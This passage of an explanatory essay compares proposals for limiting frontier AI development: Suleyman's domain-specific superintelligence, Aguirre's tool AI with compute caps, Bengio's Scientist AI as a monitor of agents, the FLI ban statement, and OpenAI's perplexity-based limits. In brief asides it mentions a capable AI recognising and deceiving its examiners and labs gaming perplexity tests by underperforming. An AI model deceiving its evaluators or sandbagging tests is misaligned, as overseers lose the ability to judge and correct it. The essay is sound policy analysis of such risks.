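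Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out smaller ones. A $5 million audit hardly matters to a company with billions in revenue but would cripple a startup that had raised $10 million. He also thought the rules would be unworkable for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use. Lawmakers could address much of this criticism by applying the rules only to the most powerful models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that anyone can download and change, but exempting small models would be a reasonable concession to get a law that covered the leading labs.

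Even if the rules would help Anthropic, the labs may still be racing. A company can want to escape a dangerous race and also to be ahead when it ends. By early December, the companies had signed a voluntary agreement at the White House, but Congress had passed no new laws.

### Could competition make AI safer?

Amodei thinks competition can also make companies more careful. He founded Anthropic partly to start a "race to the top", in which labs compete to be responsible. For example, when a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. After a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

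This is plausible, because good researchers are scarce and can choose where to work. It would weaken the last step of the racing argument, since a lab that cut its safety work might lose the people it needs to win. But the evidence is Amodei's own account of his company's influence. He also admits that a lab has more influence when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. A lab could use this argument to justify almost any speed.

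The term AGI itself is probably not what drives the race. Anthropic avoids the term but has ended up in much the same contest as OpenAI, which put AGI in its mission. If OpenAI dropped the term, it would still have the same rivals and investors.

Belief in some decisive threshold may still be driving the racing. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the threshold people feared most by November 2026 was recursive self-improvement, which some thought might arrive by the following summer. Recursive self-improvement fits the racing argument better than AGI does, because a lab whose AI can train a stronger successor has a clearer way to pull ahead. OpenAI's goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 leads fairly directly towards it. A lab could keep that goal after giving up AGI and have as much reason to hurry as before.

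### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development could become a competitive race that leaves too little time for safety. It promised that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but the Charter suggests that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

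Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports the idea. If there are only two labs and one joins the other, the race ends. But when five equally hostile labs know nothing about each other's abilities, one dropping out lowers the chance of disaster only from 80% to 75% in the paper's example.

OpenAI has to define success before it can judge whether a rival has a better-than-even chance of it. Suppose its forecasters think that, within two years, a rival has an 80% chance of building a machine as good as most people at most things, a 55% chance of building one that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and a 10% chance of building one that beats the smartest humans at everything. The promise applies under the first two definitions but not the third. The Charter uses the second but doesn't specify whether physical work counts, and counting it could easily lower the 55% estimate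 to below 50%.

Disagreement about whether AGI has already arrived makes the promise even harder to apply. Brockman thinks "we're there". If he is right and OpenAI got there first, no other project can beat it to AGI, so the promise no longer has any use. But today's models fall short of the Charter's own definition, so the promise still stands under it. Altman expected OpenAI to have, by the end of 2026, an internal system that he would call AGI. Anthropic's models are about as good as OpenAI's, so it may be equally close. It also has a reasonable claim to be a safety-conscious project, but OpenAI is still competing with it.

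OpenAI could fairly reply that the promise covers only a project that gets close "before we do", and that neither lab is clearly ahead. But on that reading the promise doesn't apply to a close race, which is the most dangerous kind in the model. To keep the promise, OpenAI's managers would also have to conclude that a rival was both ahead of them and trustworthy, and then give up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

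Microsoft had strong commercial reasons to insist on clearer terms when its contract with OpenAI depended on AGI. Nobody is in a similar position to enforce the Charter's promise. OpenAI could make the promise easier to invoke by replacing AGI with a condition that outsiders can check, such as a rival's model doing most of that rival's research, and by letting an independent panel decide when that condition has been met.

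## What goals have been proposed instead?

A clearer trigger for OpenAI's promise would still leave the company aiming for AGI, but other proposals would change the aim. Mustafa Suleyman, Anthony Aguirre and Yoshua Bengio each describe a different kind of system for labs to build. A public statement from 2025 and a 2026 proposal by OpenAI's leaders concern how far labs may take AI development.

### Superintelligence for one field at a time

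In November 2025 Suleyman announced that Microsoft would work towards "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that tackles particular problems, tends to be "domain specific" and has limited autonomy. He rejected "narratives about a race to AGI" and contrasted his goal with a system designed to beat all humans at all tasks, which is close to what he had called AGI in 2023. A lab with his goal would start with a problem, such as diagnosing illness or storing energy, and build a system to solve it. He argued that specialised systems would be easier to control than one system that could do everything, and that people would still get almost all the benefits of AI.

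Suleyman's main example is MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft. He writes that it solved 85% of a set of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors "max out at about 20%".

Nori and colleagues (2025) built the test and explain it in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 published cases into a kind of game. The player starts with a few lines about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests, each of which has a price. A language model holds the case file and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. When the player settles on a diagnosis, another model compares it with the published one.

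MAI-DxO plays this game by having a single general-purpose language model act as a panel of five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, one picks the next tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost and one checks for errors. The best results came from o3, the same OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard on the programming olympiad.

| Player | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
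|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 79% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, watching costs | 80% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, aiming for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

o3 alone accounted for about nine-tenths of MAI-DxO's lead over the doctors. Adding the panel mostly saved money, or raised accuracy by about seven percentage points if the researchers let it spend freely. MAI-DxO is therefore a general model with a specialised program around it, which makes it a poor example of how to avoid generality. AlphaFold is a much better example because it can predict protein structures and do very little else.

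The specialised program may still make the model safer to use, because a system that can only ask questions and suggest tests has few ways to do harm. But somebody has to train the general model first and control it during training. If every lab had strictly followed Suleyman's approach, there might have been no o3 for Microsoft to use.

The comparison with doctors is also less impressive than it sounds. The 20% was the doctors' average, not their maximum. All 21 were generalists, and the researchers did not let them consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet, as they would with a baffling patient. Suleyman adds that doctors need many more expensive tests. That is true when they are compared with the cheaper version of MAI-DxO, but the version that scored 85% spent more than twice as much as the doctors. Since every patient in the test had a serious illness, nobody knows how often the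 system would alarm healthy people.

Suleyman's other plans also suggest that "domain specific" is a loose description. He wants everyone to have an AI companion that helps them learn, work and feel supported, a purpose about as broad as a chatbot's. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*, he told Business Insider that Microsoft must "train frontier models of all scales" to be self-sufficient, which is hard to distinguish from what OpenAI and Google DeepMind do.

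Microsoft has since put more emphasis on control than on specialisation. In December 2025 Suleyman promised not to continue developing a system with "the potential to run away from us" (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence*, 2025). In September 2026 the company published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, a 37-page document that will guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). In an interview, Suleyman described it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

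Herrera (2026) writes in *Microsoft AI chief* that the code sets out a clear chain of command and a set of constraints. A completely general model could follow a chain of command, so this safeguard doesn't depend on keeping AI narrow. Microsoft also wrote the code for itself. Suleyman told Herrera that labs should disclose how capable their models are to "responsible third parties", but he admitted that nobody had yet identified a neutral one or worked out what its staff would do inside a lab.

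### Tools instead of agents

Aguirre would restrict AI systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. In *Keep the Future Human*, he reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and argues that the danger comes from this combination. AlphaFold is highly intelligent but narrow, and it does nothing until somebody gives it a protein. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. A chatbot that waits for questions can be general and fairly intelligent without much autonomy. A system with all three properties could do a person's whole job without supervision, but it could also pursue a plan that nobody wanted.

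*Chapter 4* of Keep The Future Human proposes that labs build what it calls tool AI, a mixture of narrow systems and general ones at roughly human level, with "guaranteed control". Its examples are advanced coding assistants and research tools. Labs could keep improving these but would not build a general expert that ran projects by itself.

The same chapter describes what people would lose by choosing Tool AI over full AGI. In a research hospital, an AGI could read every new medical paper, suggest diagnoses, manage clinical trials and arrange the staff rota, all at least as well as the hospital's best specialists, and it could do this for several hospitals at once. But a criminal gang could use the same system to hack and blackmail thousands of people at once. Tool AI could help with each of the hospital's tasks, but doctors and managers would still have to coordinate them.

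Aguirre (2025) doesn't expect labs to hold back voluntarily. In Chapter 8 of the essay, he argues that AGI isn't inevitable and proposes ways for governments to prevent it. These include a legal cap of 10^27 calculations for training a model and another cap on how fast a system may run. He would also make developers strictly liable for systems that combine all three properties, so that victims would not need to prove negligence.

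A cap on computation is easy to state and fairly easy to check, because large training runs need enormous data centres. But it becomes less restrictive as methods improve. If researchers halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year, after five years a lab could train a model within the cap that would originally have needed 32 times as much computation. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and every reduction would annoy companies that had planned around the previous limit.

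In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his colleagues propose a non-autonomous "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events but has no goals and takes no actions. One part would produce theories that might explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Labs usually train a model to imitate human writing and then reward it for good results, but the Scientist AI would try to explain the writing instead. Given a text that says the Earth is flat, it would look for reasons someone might have written that, without learning to repeat it.

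Scientist AI would also keep several theories in mind and average their predictions. Suppose an engineer asks whether a new chemical process might explode. The system gives one theory a 90% chance of being right, and under that theory the risk of an explosion is 0.1%. It gives a second theory a 10% chance, and under that one the risk is 50%. Its answer is:

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

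A system that used only the theory it rated most likely would have put the risk at 0.1%, and the engineer might have gone ahead. Bengio and his colleagues want to use this caution to supervise other AI. Whenever an agent was about to act, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and software would block the action if the chance was too high. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to develop the idea.

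The main objection to both tool AI and Scientist AI is that a user can easily turn an adviser into an agent. Someone could ask which of ten commands is most likely to break into a company's network, run the best one, report what happened and ask again. A short program could automate these steps. Bengio and his colleagues recognise that people could misuse their system, so its owners would have to control who used it and for what. The danger would then come from people's goals instead of the machine's. That is an improvement if the main worry is an AI that escapes control, but it does not help against criminals who use the system.

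Labs also have commercial reasons to prefer agents. A business that wants its accounts done will pay more for a system that does them than for one that gives excellent accounting advice. Scientist AI might still sell well as a way to supervise agents, since companies that use agents have to worry about what those agents will do.

### A ban with conditions

The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, published the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". In a short introduction, it welcomes AI tools and describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

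Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Other early signatories, who had little in common politically, included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry. The heads of the largest labs were not among the first signatories, and two weeks later Suleyman announced his superintelligence team. The number of signatures later passed 100,000.

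A lab that accepted the Statement could still pursue AGI under a looser definition. A machine as good as most people at most things doesn't significantly outperform all humans, so the ban wouldn't cover it. But under Suleyman's 2023 definition, a ban on superintelligence would cover almost anything that counted as AGI. In practice, the lab would have difficulty knowing when to stop, because models already outperform nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics and nobody has agreed how many other skills would amount to "essentially all".

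The conditions for lifting the ban are vague too. The Statement doesn't specify which countries' public has to agree, or how large a majority of scientists makes a consensus. Polls can measure public support. In a survey of 2,000 US adults commissioned by the institute, 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built, while 5% favoured fast, lightly regulated development.

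Critics can also object that scientists have no way to agree that superintelligence is safe before anyone has built it. This is partly right, since some dangers may appear only in very capable systems. But regulators often demand evidence of safety before they allow a product. Drug companies test a medicine in the laboratory, on animals and then on a few volunteers before selling it to millions. AI researchers could similarly test their methods of control on weaker systems. However, animal tests sometimes mislead, and tests on a weak AI might be even less reliable if a strong one can recognise and deceive its examiners.

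A ban would also need support from every country that could build superintelligence, and it would delay discoveries that only superintelligence could make. How much the delay matters depends on how many important problems neither people nor more limited AI could solve. Nobody knows how many there are, but the people who signed the Statement evidently thought the delay was worth it.

### Limits that can rise

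By October 2026, some people close to the labs were considering a limit on AI's intelligence. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) reported that several speakers at The Curve, a Berkeley conference for lab executives, officials and researchers, said such a limit might be necessary. The conference rules prevented him from naming them. He suggested that labs might restrict the number of copies of a system that can run, or the use of the best models for AI research. But he thought that no single lab or country could impose a cap, and that nobody yet had the means to enforce one.

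OpenAI took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Altman and Brockman argue that the aim of empowering people is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. They propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and want labs to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman also write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than have humanity lose control of its future.

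This is a notable change for a company whose stated goal was to build systems that outperform humans. A lab that adopted the proposal would publish a measure of its models' ability, stop at an agreed level and gather evidence on safety before going further. It could still build what most definitions count as AGI, and eventually superintelligence.

Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That seems too harsh, because a limit that can be raised is still a limit if the labs can't raise it themselves. It is unclear whether they could, because Altman and Brockman didn't say who would check that labs followed the rules. As Constantin points out, they also didn't say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a lab that broke it. They did say that the first limit should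 depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

Those gaps matter more here than they would in a mission statement. Suppose a lab discovers after training a model that the model exceeds the limit. The lab might have to delete the model, or it might only have to keep it off the market and could still use it for research. In the second case, the lab could use the model to develop a better one, and the limit would do little to slow the lab down.

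### What perplexity measures

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring models by perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it didn't see in training, and a lower score is better. The idea comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from one simple process, training a model to predict a huge amount of data.

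A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Suppose two models have read "She put the kettle" and the text continues "on to make tea". The table shows the probability each model gave to the actual next token.

| Next token | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| on | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| to | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| make | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| tea | 0.25 | 0.5 |
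| All four multiplied together | 0.0156 (1 in 64) | 0.16 (1 in 6.25) |

For n tokens, the formula is:

perplexity = (1 ÷ the product of the probabilities)^(1/n)

Model A's perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83. Its average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among 2.83 equally likely tokens. Model B's perplexity is the fourth root of 6.25, or about 1.58, so B is the better predictor. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

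OpenAI reports the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is about 1.04 for A and 0.46 for B. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* ("OpenAI wants to measure the pace of AI by perplexity"), OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on a collection of the company's internal code. That score corresponds to choosing among about 2.7 tokens.

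Perplexity has a practical advantage over most benchmarks because developers can calculate it throughout training. A lab could watch the score fall and stop training at the limit. Unlike Aguirre's cap on calculations, perplexity also accounts for better methods. If researchers find a way to train an equally good predictor with half the computing power, its perplexity stays the same. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural measure for such limits, in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

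Mowshowitz supports publishing the scores but sees two obvious problems. Perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and labs now get much of their progress from later stages. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores in OpenAI's figures, although GPT-5.2 was released almost three years later and could do far more. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have permitted most of what OpenAI built in between.

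Scores from different labs are also hard to compare, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a third model gives "on to make tea" the same overall chance as Model A, 1 in 64, but splits it into eight tokens instead of four. Its perplexity is the eighth root of 64, or about 1.68, which looks better than Model A's 2.83 even though the prediction is equally good. Labs could fix this by averaging over letters instead of tokens. They would also need a shared set of test documents that no lab had used in training. OpenAI's private code is unsuitable because its rivals can't see it.

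Perplexity has a more basic flaw as a way to limit AI "relative to people". In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a fairly small language model of the time. Measured strictly by perplexity, machines passed the human level years before anyone thought of them as superintelligent. Labs would therefore have to decide which perplexity scores corresponded to which abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of the labs, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores.

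A lab could also cheat by training a model to do slightly worse on the test documents, so inspectors would need access to the model itself. Perplexity would probably work best as an early warning, which inspectors could use to decide when to test a model's actual abilities, such as hacking and deceiving its supervisors.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Can people measure it? | Can one lab adopt it alone? | What would people give up? |
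|---|---|---|---|
| Humanist superintelligence | Accuracy in one field, yes; "humanist", no | Yes, but less careful rivals may move faster | Work that needs one system to combine many fields |
| Tool AI | Computing power, yes; autonomy, only roughly | Yes, but the caps need governments | Systems that run whole projects unaided |
| Scientist AI | Accuracy of predictions, yes; absence of goals, hardly | Yes | AI that does the work as well as advising on it |
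| Statement on Superintelligence | Public support, yes; scientific consensus, only roughly | A lab can hold back, but a ban needs governments | Anything only superintelligence could do, until the conditions hold |
| Capability limits | Perplexity, yes; ability relative to people, no | It can publish scores, but shared limits need other labs | Speed, and possibly some abilities, depending on the limits |

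Each of the five proposals includes something measurable, but only as a stand-in for what its proposers care about. Aguirre wants to limit the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, but a cap on computing power only makes that combination harder to build. OpenAI wants people to stay in control, but a perplexity score measures how well a model predicts text. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues asked AI researchers for more specific goals, and these proposals suggest that the difficulty is finding one that is both specific and worth aiming for.

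A single lab could start building tools or a Scientist AI now, but that wouldn't stop others from building AGI. Suleyman admits that less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster than his own. The Statement and OpenAI's limits address this by covering everyone, which also makes them hard to put into practice. OpenAI did pause its most advanced training on its own in September 2026, and Altman and Brockman cite the "real competitive cost" as a reason for shared rules. A company could also combine these approaches by building specialised tools, using something like Scientist AI to supervise its agents, and supporting a legal limit on all of them.

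How much people would lose by choosing the narrower goals depends on how often they need a system that can work alone. Thousands of agents produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and neither tool AI nor Scientist AI would allow such agents. Mathematicians would have had to direct the search themselves, which might have taken much longer. Medical diagnosis would lose far less, because a doctor could still describe a patient to a very capable adviser, ask which test to order next and then decide whether to order it.
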